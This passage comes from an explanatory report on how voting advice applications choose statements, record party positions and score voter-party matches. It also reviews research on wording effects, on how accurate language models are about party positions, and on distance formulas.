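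Berdoz and colleagues looked for the underlying dimensions that best explain differences in people's answers to the Swiss questionnaire Smartvote. Three dimensions captured over half of the variation among candidates but only about 30% among voters. This suggests that a voter's answer on one issue is a fairly poor guide to her answer on another, so leaving out a statement loses information that the others can't replace.

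### How wording moves answers

Researchers tested the wording of statements during the municipal election in Utrecht in March 2014, using a tool that Kieskompas had made for the city. The tool had 30 statements, and its more than 41,000 visitors were randomly assigned to one of five versions. One version had no headers above the statements. The other four had headers, which the researchers varied for 17 of the statements. For example, a statement about raising parking charges appeared under "Nature and environment", a theme associated with left-wing parties, or under "Transportation", which they classed as right-wing.

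In *Issue framing in online voting advice applications*, Kamoen, van de Pol and colleagues (2019) analysed the answers of 27,404 users to statements with a left-wing header, a right-wing header or no header. Answers were more left-wing with either kind of header than with none, but only among users with less education and interest in politics. The researchers had expected each kind of header to shift answers in its own direction, and they suggest that a supposedly right-wing header such as "Finance" may have made some people think of public investment in poorer groups rather than the cost to taxpayers.

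The reported effect sizes for the two kinds of header are 0.88 and 0.97. These are in Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups divided by a standard deviation, and researchers usually call 0.8 large. But here the divisor was the spread between the statements' average answers, which is much narrower than the spread between individual people's answers. The figures also describe a hypothetical user who scores zero for political sophistication, which is below the lowest possible score. For users with the lowest possible score, the model implies a shift of about 0.15 points on a five-point answer scale.

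The evidence that adding a header changes answers is weaker than it first looks. *Positive vs. Negative* (Holleman, Kamoen and colleagues, 2016) used the same experiment but left out the version without headers because it differed from the other four in several ways. Comparing left-wing with right-wing headers is cleaner, and their effects were only about 0.02 points apart, so there is little sign that the choice between them mattered on average.

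Holleman and colleagues studied the difference between positive and negative wording. Survey researchers have known since 1941 that people answer differently when asked whether to "forbid" something than when asked whether to "allow" it. In an experiment that year, 75% of respondents would not allow public speeches against democracy, but only 54% would forbid them. Their Utrecht study presented 16 statements in both a positive and a negative form. For six, the negative form used an opposite, such as "ban" for "allow", and for ten it used an explicit negative such as "not".

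Users expressed slightly more favorable attitudes toward something when the statement proposed to ban it than when it proposed to allow it. On the five-point scale, the average attitude was 3.08 with the negative wording and 3.03 with the positive (*d* = 0.13), as if one user in 20 had moved by one point. With explicit negatives, the averages were 3.00 and 2.98 (*d* = 0.05). For opposites such as "ban" and "allow", the effect ranged from 0.39 among the least politically sophisticated users to 0.06 among the most sophisticated.

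The effect varies a lot around these averages. Holleman and colleagues estimate that for 80% of statements with such opposites, it lies between −0.59 and +0.69 points. A builder can't tell in advance which statements' wording will shift answers, or in which direction. Neither study measured whether anyone's best match changed, though it easily could with two parties as close as A and B. The users most open to these effects also have the most to learn from a voting aid.

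Kamoen and colleagues suggest that builders either drop the headers or show every user an equal number of left-wing and right-wing ones at random. Dropping them seems simpler. Builders can't drop the choice between "ban" and "allow" in the same way, because a statement needs some wording, and Holleman and colleagues do not claim to know which form is better.

### Drafting with a language model

Builders of voting advice applications in Japan often have only a few weeks to write their statements. Buryakov, Kovacs and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing the design of voting advice applications with BERT language model*, tried to save them time with BERT, a language model Google researchers developed in 2018. Their system groups sentences from party manifestos by topic and compares each group with 185 statements from earlier Japanese and European applications. It selects the old statements that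 closely resemble what parties are writing about now, without writing new ones, and lists the five most similar manifesto sentences under each, with the party's name. The team behind the application FokusJapan used the output before the upper house election of July 2022. Nine of their 20 statements came from the system and the other 11 from reading manifestos.

The system can only suggest statements that some earlier application used, so it tends to miss issues that earlier builders overlooked. Buryakov and colleagues are therefore too generous in calling its suggestions "bias-free". They added the European statements to widen the range, and one of the nine statements that FokusJapan used, on gradually reducing pensions, had appeared in both European and Japanese tools. The suggestions also depend on the source text. Manifestos produced 26 statements and a collection of over two million YouTube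 comments produced 14, with only two in common. FokusJapan's nine were mostly about the economy, whereas the comments led to statements about North Korea, China and defence.

A current assistant could write hundreds of new statements in minutes, so builders would not need the old lists. Someone would still have to choose among the new statements, which would already reflect what the assistant treats as an issue. Builders can at least check the final selection. If they survey some voters on the shortlist, they can repeat the Belgian simulation and see how many people's best match depends on which statements are dropped. Walgrave and colleagues say that builders do not systematically check this when choosing statements.

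### Selection through follow-up questions

If an assistant has no fixed list of statements, it selects them as it goes along through what it asks next, what it treats as related and when it stops.

Suppose the voter with eight opinions opens by saying that she worries about energy. The assistant could naturally follow up by asking about nuclear power stations, which would put party A ahead, or about home insulation, which would put party B ahead. It might then move from nuclear power to cars, or from insulation to buses, and one party would lead by two to nothing after two questions.

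Stopping early can create a false winner even if the questions come in random order. Suppose the assistant names a party as soon as that party is two matches ahead, and a voter's eight answers would give a tie, with four matches for A and four for B. Those matches can come in 70 different orders, and in 54 of them (77%) the assistant would name a winner. Neither party gains across many such voters if the order is random. If the assistant tends to start with topics that suit A, most of the false winners will be A.

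*Fast and Adaptive Questionnaires for Voting Advice Applications* (Bachmann, Sarasua and Bernstein, 2024) presents a more careful way to choose the next question, based on the user's earlier answers. The researchers wanted to improve on condensed questionnaires like Smartvote's, whose recommendations they found to be less than 40% accurate. Smartvote's short version has about 30 questions and its full version over 70, according to the University of Zurich, where the researchers work. *Estimating the Recommendation Certainty in Candidate‐Based Voting Advice Applications* (Bachmann, van der Weijden and colleagues, 2026) addresses when to stop asking questions. Its algorithm estimates how stable a recommendation is when the user has left questions unanswered, and Garzia and colleagues report that it beat simpler rules of thumb in simulations.

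Unlike an ordinary conversation, this kind of adaptive questionnaire has a fixed pool of questions and a stated rule for choosing among them, so an outsider can rerun it and check for bias towards one party.

Users also answer later questions less often. In Smartvote's full questionnaire, the share who answered fell by about 0.12 percentage points with each position, from roughly 96% at the start to 87% at the end. Berdoz and colleagues estimate that putting a party's best questions first would raise its recommendations by at most 6%. The effect is probably larger in a conversation, where a user can answer three questions and then ask for a recommendation.

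An assistant also writes each question anew, so one voter may get "ban" and another "allow". The sentences before the question can act like a header. The Utrecht experiment suggests that small changes of this kind have small effects on average. But it varied only a few words at a time, and an assistant may write a whole paragraph before asking what the user thinks.

Letting users name the issues leaves the assistant much less choice over which statements to use. A voter who cares about housing can raise it even if the assistant's developers didn't think of it. But people are likely to name issues in the news, which helps some parties more than others. Political scientists say that a party "owns" an issue if it has a strong reputation and a popular position on it. Walgrave and colleagues expect statements on an issue to benefit the party that owns it. If crime dominates the last week of a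 campaign, many voters will ask about it, and the party that owns the issue may do well in those conversations even if no one intended it.

The Japanese YouTube comments hint at how much users' agenda can differ from the parties'. The commenters were hardly typical voters, and many were presumably reacting to a video they had just watched. But voters who come to an assistant straight from the news are in a similar position.

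A reasonable compromise is for the assistant to start with the user's own issues, then offer some she hasn't mentioned from a published list and tell her how many are left. She can always decline. The list is also practical because parties can answer it before the election. If the user raises an issue that isn't on it, the assistant has to work out the parties' positions itself.

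## Recording where parties and candidates stand

To find out where a party stands on binding referendums, an operator can ask the party, ask political scientists, or look at the party's writings and voting record. These methods don't always give the same answer. If the operator records one position wrongly, two parties as close as A and B can switch places in the ranking.

### Ask the party or judge for it

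Parties answer the Wahl-O-Mat's statements themselves, choosing agree, disagree or neutral and giving their reasons. A party knows its own policy best and has to stand by what it publishes. But because the tool matches voters on these answers, parties also have an incentive to answer strategically, and *Measuring Issue Congruence in Western Europe* (Gatti, 2026) cites research suggesting that they do. For example, a party might support a popular measure it has no plans to pass, or answer "neutral" where its voters are divided.

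A party's explanation can clarify its position in ways a one-word answer can't. *GermanPartiesQA* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Saxony-Anhalt's 2021 election. The AfD disagreed with a statement proposing permanent police guards for Jewish institutions, but its explanation began "We want to permanently ensure the protection". A user who saw only "disagree" might have thought the party opposed the aim as well as the measure.

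Expert surveys ask experts, rather than the parties themselves, where each party stands. In the Chapel Hill Expert Survey, which Atkinson and Saproza used for their formula, political scientists place each party on scales for issues such as immigration, and researchers average the results. Experts can take account of factions that a manifesto doesn't mention, but they make the most mistakes about parties that are new, small or out of government. The scales are also broad, so a party's position on redistribution doesn't show whether it would cap private rents.

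Manifestos are public, so anyone can check a coder's reading of them. A coder can search one for a position on a single statement, but the best-known academic dataset, from the Manifesto Project, measures how much a party writes about an issue. Its coders split each manifesto into short segments, assign every segment to a policy category and report each category's share of the text. A party can therefore look more committed to an issue by writing more about it. The category names can also mislead. *Knowing Which, Not How Much* (Attia and Chudziak, 2026) points out that "Economic Goals" covers only general remarks that fit no other economic category, so a party with a detailed economic programme scores low on it.

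Votes in parliament are harder to fake than promises, but they cover only parties that already hold seats and questions that were put to a vote. A governing party may also vote against its own programme to honour a coalition agreement.

Kieskompas combines several of these methods. Experts place each party using its published texts, the party places itself, and the two sides discuss any differences. The experts can ask for evidence for a flattering claim, and the party can point to a passage the experts missed. This seems the best method for a voting advice application, though if a party doesn't reply, the experts have to decide alone.

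### How far the methods agree

Gatti compared three sources for the 2014 European Parliament election: the Chapel Hill survey, coded manifestos and euandi, a Europe-wide voting advice application that uses the Kieskompas method. Gatti used each source to calculate how far 60 parties in 12 countries stood from their own voters on five issues. The table shows the correlations between the results, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no linear relationship.

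| Issue | Experts and euandi | Manifestos and euandi | Manifestos and experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| European integration | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Redistribution | 0.56 | −0.09 | −0.11 |
| Gender issues | 0.46 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Immigration | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| Environment | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.25 |

Garzia and colleagues describe these results as "broad convergence", which somewhat overstates the agreement. The expert and euandi placements match moderately well, but on redistribution the manifesto placements match neither.

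Some of the disagreement with euandi may come from the voters, since euandi used its own users' opinions while the other two sources used the same voter survey. Differences between voters can't explain the −0.11 between manifestos and experts, where only the party positions differ. Da Silva, Reiljan and colleagues (2021) compared party positions directly and were more positive about euandi's reliability. They too found that it agreed especially well with the expert survey.

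The positions taken from manifestos were closer to euandi's for parties that wrote more about the five issues, and further from them for parties new to euandi. Experts' placements differed more from euandi's where the experts disagreed with each other. So the least certain positions tend to be those of the parties voters know least about.

An operator should therefore use the same method for all parties. Suppose most parties answer a questionnaire, and the operator estimates where the others stand from the share of their manifestos devoted to each position. Gatti notes that such estimates are less likely to be extreme, so the parties that didn't answer could look more moderate than they are.

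### A documented procedure

Coders need written rules for vague and contradictory evidence. *A Global Voting Advice Application for the US Election* (Etienne, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) describes the rules that Kieskompas and its partners used to code the positions of Joe Biden and Donald Trump in 2020, and of Trump and Kamala Harris in 2024. Newspapers in several countries published the voting advice tools, which reached 724,294 users.

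In 2024, two coders separately placed both candidates on 62 statements, and a third settled their disagreements. The first two coders' agreement was 0.78, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. The 2020 budget was smaller, so two coders checked a subset of the 29 statements and one coded the rest.

Coders looked first for official platforms, speeches and interviews. If they found nothing, they turned to related positions or reliable media reports, and then to voting records. Every position needed one to three sources. When sources conflicted, coders decided mainly by how recent each source was and how high it ranked in this order. Many of Trump's 2020 positions came from Twitter.

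Coders recorded unqualified support as "strongly agree" and conditional support as "agree". They used "neither agree nor disagree" for highly nuanced positions and "no opinion" when a candidate had said nothing. If either candidate was coded "no opinion" on a statement, the team left that statement out of the tool but kept it in the published data.

It is right to treat a nuanced position differently from silence, but dropping a statement when a candidate is silent lets candidates avoid difficult issues. If one of two candidates keeps quiet about abortion, the tool can't compare either of them on it. The problem grows with the number of parties. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026), a study of language models and Swedish politics, compares the models with parties only on the 97 propositions for which it has positions from all eight parliamentary parties. That is sensible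 in research, but in a voting tool any one of the eight could remove a proposition by not answering.

### What silence is worth

Keeping the statement means deciding how to score the silent party. Suppose two voters each answer yes or no to ten statements. Party A has a position on all ten, while Party D has a position on three and has said nothing about the rest.

The first voter agrees with A on four statements and with D on one of the three D answered. The second agrees with A on seven and with D on all three. The Wahl-O-Mat gives half a point when either the voter or the party is neutral and the other isn't, so an operator who codes D's missing answers as neutral gives D 3½ points for statements it didn't answer.

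| How the tool treats silence | First voter: A | First voter: D | Second voter: A | Second voter: D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As neutral, for half a point | 40% | **45%** | **70%** | 65% |
| Leaves the statement out for that party | **40%** | 33% | 70% | **100%** |
| As disagreement | **40%** | 10% | **70%** | 30% |

If silence counts as neutral, the first voter's best match is D, even though she disagrees with two of its three stated positions. A party that said nothing would score 50% with her and beat both. A five-point scale can favor silence even more. "Agree" is one step from the midpoint and one step from "strongly agree", so if the tool counts steps, a voter who answers "agree" matches a silent party as well as one that strongly agrees.

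Batzner and colleagues' data show the same effect with a language model in place of a party. They asked Claude 2.1 for its own answers to Wahl-O-Mat statements, and it mostly chose "neutral". With half points for near matches, its agreement with each of six parties, from the Left to the AfD, was between 51% and 57%. Counting only identical answers lowered the range to 4% to 14%.

Leaving out the statements on which D is silent gives the second voter a 100% match based on three answers. A party could exploit this by taking only popular positions. Counting silence as disagreement would remove that incentive, but it would also attribute positions to parties that they haven't taken and penalise small parties with short programmes.

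No single percentage handles missing positions well, so it is better to tell the second voter that she agrees with D on 3 of 3 statements and that D has no recorded position on the other 7. The operator can also require a minimum number of positions before a party appears in the ranking, as long as it announces that number before any party answers.

A party that deliberately answers "neutral" has still responded, so an operator can't treat its answer as missing. The operator can, however, show the party's reasons beside the answer. *From Global Benchmarks to Local Evaluations* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 13% of parties' answers in the last four federal editions of the Wahl-O-Mat were neutral.

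### What language models know about parties

Without a record of positions, an assistant has to rely on its training or a web search. Batzner and colleagues tested what six commercial models had learned, using 418 Wahl-O-Mat statements from ten German state elections and one federal election. They gave each model a statement and a party and asked whether the party had answered agree, disagree or neutral. Only an exact match with the party's answer counted as correct.

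GPT-4o was the most accurate and Cohere's Command the least. Accuracy was particularly low for the two big centre parties, the Social Democrats and the CDU/CSU, even though both get plenty of coverage. This may be because centre parties have more mixed positions, which are harder for a model to predict than those of a party with a sharp ideology.

Batzner and colleagues also tested whether a model's own answers changed when the user claimed to be a particular politician. When the user claimed to be the leader of the CDU/CSU's parliamentary group, GPT-4o's agreement with that party rose by over 24%, Command R+'s by over 12% and Claude 3 Sonnet's by just over 2%. Telling the model to play the politician had almost the same effect, so they see the change as role-play rather than flattery. The test doesn't show whether a model also describes the *parties'* positions differently to different users.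 That would be a more serious problem for policy matching, because the CDU's position on rents doesn't depend on who is asking.

Those six models are now old. In 2026, Dalerci and colleagues ran a larger test, asking 39 models for 4,788 official answers from 64 German parties. The best two, DeepSeek R1 and the small GPT-4o Mini, were right 67.1% of the time. Always answering "agree" would have scored 47.5%. The top ten were mostly older models, so the test is poor evidence about today's strongest assistants. Many of the parties are also tiny. Still, at 67.1% accuracy, about 12 of a party's 38 positions would be wrong, more than enough to reverse a narrow lead.

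Attia and Chudziak's test suggests a remedy, which is to have models compare parties instead of rating each one separately. They asked seven models how much eight Japanese and South Korean parties emphasised various issues in their manifestos. When the models had to pick which of four parties emphasised an issue most, they were right 58.1% of the time, against 22.2% for the best fixed guess. When they had to place one party on a four-level scale, they were right only 22.4% of the time, and giving the same answer every time would have scored 37.9%.

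Attia and Chudziak then put the correct levels for all four parties in the question, and accuracy on the second task rose to 95.6%. This was an easy test, because the model only had to repeat information given in the question, but an assistant with a good record of positions would need to do the same thing.

New and small parties have the most to lose if an assistant relies on its own knowledge. Democracy Reporting International's *Inconsistent and Unreliable* found that most of the chatbots it tested on German politics left out the positions of the Left and the BSW, a new party that had split from the Left. Atkinson and Saproza found that Gemini rarely recommended either party.

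### Candidates with little on record

Web search helps with recent announcements, but it can't find what a candidate never published. In Japan, party websites were an important source for the models that Miyazaki and Hall tested, but many candidates in American local races have little more than a short campaign page. The Dutch data protection authority found that chatbots recommended local parties significantly less often than national ones before the municipal elections of March 2026. Erikson attributes this to the chatbots having less information about local parties.

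Primaries are harder still, because candidates from the same party often agree on the main issues and voters can't use the party's platform to tell them apart. Robert Siebelink, a California Democrat, faced 61 candidates for governor, according to a New York Times report that The Philadelphia Inquirer republished. He asked Claude which candidates on his ballot best matched his values and eventually narrowed the race to two Democrats, Xavier Becerra and Tom Steyer. He completed his ballot in less than half an hour. He had no practical way of knowing whether the other 59 candidates matched his values less well or had just published less.

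The choice of evidence can also rule out candidates. Chris Johnson, a libertarian-leaning Republican in Atlanta, asked ChatGPT which candidate in Georgia's primary was the most libertarian, based on their voting history. It suggested Brad Raffensperger, the secretary of state. A candidate who had never held an office that involved casting votes could hardly have won that comparison, however libertarian their views.

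David Rand, a Cornell professor who studies AI persuasion, used a fairer source for a school board election. He gave an AI assistant an hour-long video of a campaign forum and asked which candidates best matched his values. A forum doesn't favor candidates who have published more, though it leaves out anyone who didn't attend. A short questionnaire sent to every candidate would have the same advantage, and the answers would be easier to compare. If a candidate doesn't reply, the assistant should say so and not fill the gap with a longer account of a better-documented rival.

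### A minimum record

Yamil Velez told the New York Times that AI election tools should ideally use a curated and verified database. For each position in such a database, an operator should record at least the following information, shown here for an invented party.

| Field | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Statement and position | Binding referendums: disagree |
| Quotation | "Parliament must have the final word on every law." |
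| Source | Party B's manifesto, page 14, with a saved copy |
| Date | Published 3 September, checked 20 September |
| Coders | Two people, working separately, both chose "disagree" |
| Party's reply | Contacted 21 September, confirmed 25 September |

The quotation lets a voter judge whether "disagree" is a fair reading. Parties rewrite their websites, and some amend their answers to the Wahl-O-Mat, so the operator should keep a saved copy of the earlier version and record the date of the change. If coders find no position, they should record where they looked and when they asked the party.

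Every party should get the same deadline for corrections. A party that wants to change an entry should have to point to something it has said publicly. Otherwise, it could use the correction to hide an unpopular policy from the tool's users. If the coders and the party still disagree, the operator can use the coders' reading for scoring and show the party's objection next to it.

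## Scoring the match: answer scales, distance measures and weights

Once the parties' positions are on record, an operator needs a distance measure, the formula that turns differences on individual statements into a match score. Operators use several, and two sensible formulas can put different parties first for the same voter even when no one disputes the answers.

For example, suppose a tool has four statements and codes answers on a five-point scale from −2 ("strongly disagree") through 0 ("neutral") to 2 ("strongly agree"). A voter agrees with all four, but not strongly.

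| | Statement 1 | Statement 2 | Statement 3 | Statement 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Party A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Party B | 1 | 1 | 1 | −2 |
| Party C | 2 | 2 | 2 | −1 |

Party A is neutral on all four statements. Party B gives the same answer as the voter on the first three and strongly disagrees with her on the fourth. Party C takes her side on the first three, more firmly than she does, and mildly disagrees with her on the fourth.

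### Counting agreement and measuring distance

Let vᵢ be the voter's answer to statement i and zᵢ the party's answer. The simplest rule is the agreement count, the percentage of statements on which vᵢ = zᵢ. B scores 75%, while A and C score 0%. StemWijzer counts this way and offers only "agree", "disagree" and "neither". StemWijzer's *Frequently asked questions* argues that democratic decisions work this way, since people vote for or against a proposal and slight agreement doesn't matter. The rule is too crude for a five-point scale because C gets no credit for the three statements it supports and would score the same if it strongly opposed them.

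City-block distance, also called Manhattan distance, adds up the gaps between the voter's answers and the party's:

d = Σᵢ |vᵢ − zᵢ|

The bars mean the size of the gap, regardless of direction, and Σ means the sum over all the statements. A is one step away on four statements, for a distance of 4. B is three steps away on one statement, for a distance of 3, and C's gaps add up to 5. B ranks first because it has the smallest distance.

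Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance of school geometry, extended to as many dimensions as there are statements:

d = √( Σᵢ (vᵢ − zᵢ)² )

A's distance is √4 = 2, B's is √9 = 3 and C's is √7, or about 2.65, so A now ranks first and B last.

Both formulas follow the proximity theory of voting, but they differ in how they weigh one large disagreement against several small ones. City-block distance treats a gap of three steps as three times as bad as a gap of one, while Euclidean distance squares the gaps, which makes it nine times as bad. A voter might prefer the Euclidean result if she could never support a party that strongly opposed her on one of her issues, or the city-block result if she would accept one serious disagreement to get the rest of her programme. Her four answers aren't enough to tell which she would prefer.

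Squaring the gaps also rewards parties for hedging. Suppose half the voters strongly agree with a statement and half strongly disagree. A party's average gap from them is two steps whether it answers "strongly agree", "agree" or "neutral". But its average squared gap is 8 if it strongly agrees, 5 if it agrees and 4 if it is neutral, so softening its answer brings it closer to the voters on average.

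Smartvote uses Euclidean distance, and Berdoz and colleagues found that it recommended candidates with moderate answers significantly more often. If all of a party's candidates softened their answers, for example from "yes" to "rather yes", the party could appear among the top recommendations up to 248% more often. The researchers also used a computer to search for the invented candidate who would be recommended to the most voters in each canton. In almost every canton, this candidate was among the top recommendations for more than half the voters. In Zurich, only 2 of the candidate's 75 answers were extreme. This kind of manipulation is hard to catch because "rather yes" is so close to a candidate's true answer of "yes".

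### Scoring by side

Parliament can only accept or reject a proposal to introduce binding referendums, so a voter who agrees with it and a party that strongly agrees want the same law. It seems odd to count any distance between them. Distance makes more sense for a question such as how high a tax should be, where a party can want a higher tax than the voter does. Rosema and Louwerse (2016) explain in *Response Scales in Voting Advice Applications* that critics of the proximity theory think most statements have just two sides and the scale records how strongly people feel about theirs.

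The political scientists George Rabinowitz and Stuart Macdonald turned this idea into the directional theory of voting in 1989. In their version, a voter prefers a party that takes her side and does so forcefully. The match score is the scalar product of the two sets of answers, which means multiplying them statement by statement and adding up the results:

s = Σᵢ vᵢzᵢ

A statement adds to the score if the voter and the party are on the same side and subtracts from it if they are on opposite sides. Strong answers count for more. A scores 0, B scores 1 + 1 + 1 − 2 = 1 and C scores 2 + 2 + 2 − 1 = 5. C ranks first because it has the highest score.

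In *Designing Voting Advice Applications*, a thesis on Finnish tools, Isotalo (2020) criticises Rabinowitz and Macdonald's model because a party on the voter's side scores higher the more extreme it becomes, without limit. To limit this effect, Rabinowitz and Macdonald had added an "area of acceptability", outside which voters reject a party, but they gave no clear rule for where it ends. A questionnaire with a fixed scale at least caps the score.

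An earlier directional model, which Steven Matthews proposed in 1979, ignores strength. It uses the angle θ between the two sets of answers:

cos θ = Σᵢvᵢzᵢ ÷ ( √Σᵢvᵢ² × √Σᵢzᵢ² )

The result is 1 if the voter and party point in exactly the same direction and −1 if they point in opposite directions. C scores 0.69 and B 0.19. A has no score because it is neutral on everything, so the formula would divide by zero.

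Distance and direction are more closely related than they look. Multiplying out the squared Euclidean distance gives

Σᵢ(vᵢ − zᵢ)² = Σᵢvᵢ² + Σᵢzᵢ² − 2Σᵢvᵢzᵢ

The first term on the right is the same for every party, so it can't affect their order. Ranking parties by Euclidean distance is therefore the same as ranking them by twice their directional score, minus a penalty, Σᵢzᵢ², for their own strong answers. A formula can mix the two theories by charging only part of the penalty:

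m = 2Σᵢvᵢzᵢ − βΣᵢzᵢ²

With β = 1 this gives the Euclidean ranking, and with β = 0 the directional one. A always scores 0, B scores 2 − 7β and C scores 10 − 13β. C scores highest until β reaches about 0.77, and A scores highest above that. According to Isotalo, Samuel Merrill and Bernard Grofman tested a mixed model on two European party systems and concluded that it predicted parties' actual positions best. Their result is a reason to take mixed models seriously, but it doesn't show which β is right for a particular voter.

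Directional scoring can also fail the own-party test, which is a more basic problem. Suppose a voter gives exactly B's answers (1, 1, 1, −2). Her directional score is 7 with B and 8 with C, so the tool would match her with C. A directional theorist could reply that she prefers a forceful ally to a party that merely shares her views, but few users who agreed with B on every statement are likely to accept that. City-block and Euclidean distance can't produce this result, because only a party with identical answers is at distance zero.

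### Scoring on a map

Tools such as Kieskompas also place the user and the parties on a map with two axes. An operator can make each axis by averaging the answers to several statements, then use the distance between the user and each party on the map as the match score. This assumes that a few broad attitudes, such as being left-wing or conservative, shape people's views on individual proposals.

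If statements 1 and 2 make up the horizontal axis and statements 3 and 4 the vertical one, the voter in the example is at (1, 1), A at (0, 0), B at (1, −0.5) and C at (2, 0.5). The straight-line distances from the voter are 1.41 for A, 1.50 for B and 1.12 for C, so C is the closest match. C benefits because it is one step above the voter on statement 3 and two steps below her on statement 4, and averaging partly cancels these differences.

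If the operator puts statements 1 to 3 on one axis and statement 4 on the other, nothing cancels. The distances become 1.41, 3.00 and 2.24, and A wins, so the choice of what goes on each axis has changed the winner.

Real statements often don't fit two axes well. When Rosema and Louwerse tried to build a map from a questionnaire for the Dutch city of Nijmegen, only seven of its 25 or so statements were closely enough related to either axis to use. They measured how consistent the answers to those seven were on a scale where 1 means that answers line up perfectly and researchers usually want at least 0.3. Voters' answers scored only 0.26 and 0.28 on the two axes, while parties' answers scored 0.58 and 0.66. The axes therefore described how parties differ much better than how voters do. Other maps may do better, because this questionnaire wasn't designed for a map and local politics may have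 less structure than national politics. Even so, it is safer to use a map to illustrate the match than to calculate the score from it.

In *The design effects of voting advice applications*, Louwerse and Rosema (2014) recalculated matches from the answers that users gave to StemWijzer. A majority of users would have received different advice under another spatial model, and how often a party came first depended strongly on the method. Which parties gain or lose depends on the country and the formulas compared. In Berdoz and colleagues' Swiss data, changing the distance measure could raise a party's share of the top recommendations by up to 105%. The Centre party had a larger share under Smartvote's current Euclidean measure than under its old one, which is consistent with squaring helping parties that give moderate answers.

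### How many answers, and how far apart

Shortening the scale can erase differences between parties. If the tool offers only "disagree" (−1), "neutral" (0) and "agree" (1), parties B and C both become (1, 1, 1, −1), so every formula gives them the same score. Euclidean distance also ties them with A, because all three parties are at distance 2 from the voter.

Rosema and Louwerse studied this effect with De Stem Van, a tool for the 2014 Dutch local elections in which users and parties moved a slider along a line. The software recorded 101 positions. The researchers took 7,318 users in three municipalities, converted everyone's answers to shorter scales and compared the results, using Euclidean distance.

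| Length of scale | Users with the same best match as on the 101-point scale | Correlation with the original party distances |
|---|---|---|
| 11 points | 89% | 0.99 |
| 5 points | 73% | 0.95 |
| 4 points | 71% | 0.91 |
| 3 points | 64% | 0.83 |
| 2 points | 49% | 0.61 |

On a five-point scale, about a quarter of users lost their original best match, although their distances to all the parties barely changed. The best match changes easily because several parties are often close to the top. The 49% figure for a two-point scale is worrying for tools that offer only "agree" and "disagree". As expected, results changed less for people who mostly chose the ends of the slider.

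These figures probably understate the effect of scale length. The researchers counted a voter's match as unchanged if any of the tied top parties overlapped. They also converted old answers to a shorter scale instead of asking people again, and people may answer differently when they have fewer options. But the 101-point result isn't a reliable standard for judging the others. Surveys that Rosema and Louwerse review suggest that answers on five- or seven-point scales are more reliable than yes-or-no answers, and that reliability falls again above about ten points. Few people know whether their agreement with a rent cap is 68 or 74 out of 100. Five to ten options seem reasonable for a tool that measures distance.

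The operator also has to decide how far apart the answers are. Coding them as −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 assumes, without evidence, that "strongly agree" is as far from "agree" as "agree" is from "neutral". *Hidden Distances* (Knudsen, Høst-Madsen and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption on the Kandidattest, which the Danish media outlet Altinget runs with the public broadcaster DR. Users choose among four answers, but the formula also includes a neutral point that they can't select. Without that point, "agree" would be as close to "disagree" as to "strongly agree".

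The researchers kept the step from neutral to "agree" at 1 and called the step from "agree" to "strongly agree" α. If α is close to zero, only the side people are on matters. As α grows, differences in strength count for more. In the A, B and C example, doubling α from 1 to 2 moves the strong answers to −3 and 3. The city-block distances become 4 for A, 4 for B and 8 for C, so B loses its lead and ties with A.

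Knudsen and colleagues used the real answers of 858 candidates in Denmark's 2026 general election. Altinget keeps no user data, so the researchers created 10,000 artificial voters by copying candidates in proportion to their parties' votes and randomly changing some answers. Doubling α changed the top candidate for 37.7% of these voters and the top party for 21.9%. Low values of α favoured candidates with strong views and gave some parties up to 19.6% more recommendations. Moderates and female candidates did better at high values.

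These percentages include cases where a tie appeared or disappeared, so some voters counted as switching still had their old match among the top candidates. Real voters may also be less consistent than copies of politicians. The researchers' estimate that α could shift 4 to 13 of Denmark's 175 seats is even less certain, because it also depends on how many people say they follow such advice. The most important finding for operators is that α, a number most users have never heard of, can change the top party for about one voter in five.

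### Weights the user sets and weights she can't see

If wᵢ is the weight of statement i, the city-block formula becomes

d = Σᵢ wᵢ|vᵢ − zᵢ|

Suppose the voter marks statement 4 as important and the tool doubles its weight. The distances become 5 for A, 6 for B and 7 for C, so A overtakes B. That seems right, since B strongly opposes her on the issue she cares about most. But A takes the lead only if the weight is above 1.5, and she never said how much more important the issue was, so she might have meant a weight of 1.2 or 10.

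Romero Moreno and colleagues (2020), in *Learning VAAs*, find no sound reason for tools to double a weight rather than multiply it by another number. Asking for a rating from 1 to 10 would be more exact, but they think it demands too much of users. Isotalo adds that many people ignore the weighting option.

Even the number 2 means different things in different tools. Smartvote multiplies each gap by its weight *before* squaring it:

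d = √( Σᵢ (wᵢ(vᵢ − zᵢ))² )

A weight of 2 therefore has the same effect as asking the question four times, and a weight of ½ makes it count as a quarter of a question. The Danish Kandidattest doubles the distance when the voter marks a question as important and triples it if the candidate has marked it too. If two candidates disagree equally with the voter on that question, the one who marked it is therefore scored as further from the voter on it.

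Tools should ask about importance separately from agreement, as StemWijzer does after the last statement. A voter can strongly agree that shops should open on Sundays but hardly care about the issue, and have only a mild preference on pensions but base her vote on them. A tool that treated "strongly agree" as a sign of importance would give Sunday opening too much weight and pensions too little.

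The exact weights have a modest effect on parties' overall results. Berdoz and colleagues replaced Smartvote's weights with much stronger ones (1/10 and 10) and much weaker ones (9/10 and 10/9). Among voters who had weighted at least one question, this changed a party's share of the top recommendations by at most about 15%, far less than changing the distance measure could. The weights could still decide the result for a voter who matches two parties almost equally well.

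If nobody sets any weights, topics with more statements have more influence on the match. Groot's *Criteria to Evaluate Voting Indicators and a Recipe for a New One* reports that four of the 30 statements in the 2002 StemWijzer were about traffic and the environment, and three were about the labour market and social security. Voters who cared equally about the two areas were therefore giving traffic and the environment more influence without knowing it.

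Letting users double the weight of a whole theme created another problem. StemWijzer filed a statement about closing shops on Sundays under social and economic policy, but Groot thought it belonged with the ethical issues because the parties' positions on it followed their positions on euthanasia. A user who doubled the economic theme because she was worried about jobs also doubled the weight of a statement that mostly divided religious parties from secular ones.

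An operator can reduce this effect by giving each topic the same total weight and dividing it among the topic's statements. This makes the weighting visible, but somebody still has to decide what counts as a topic. Another option is the Mahalanobis distance, a statistical formula that gives less weight to differences on statements whose answers usually go together. It needs data on how people answer, and few users could check the result by hand.

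### Skipped questions and percentages

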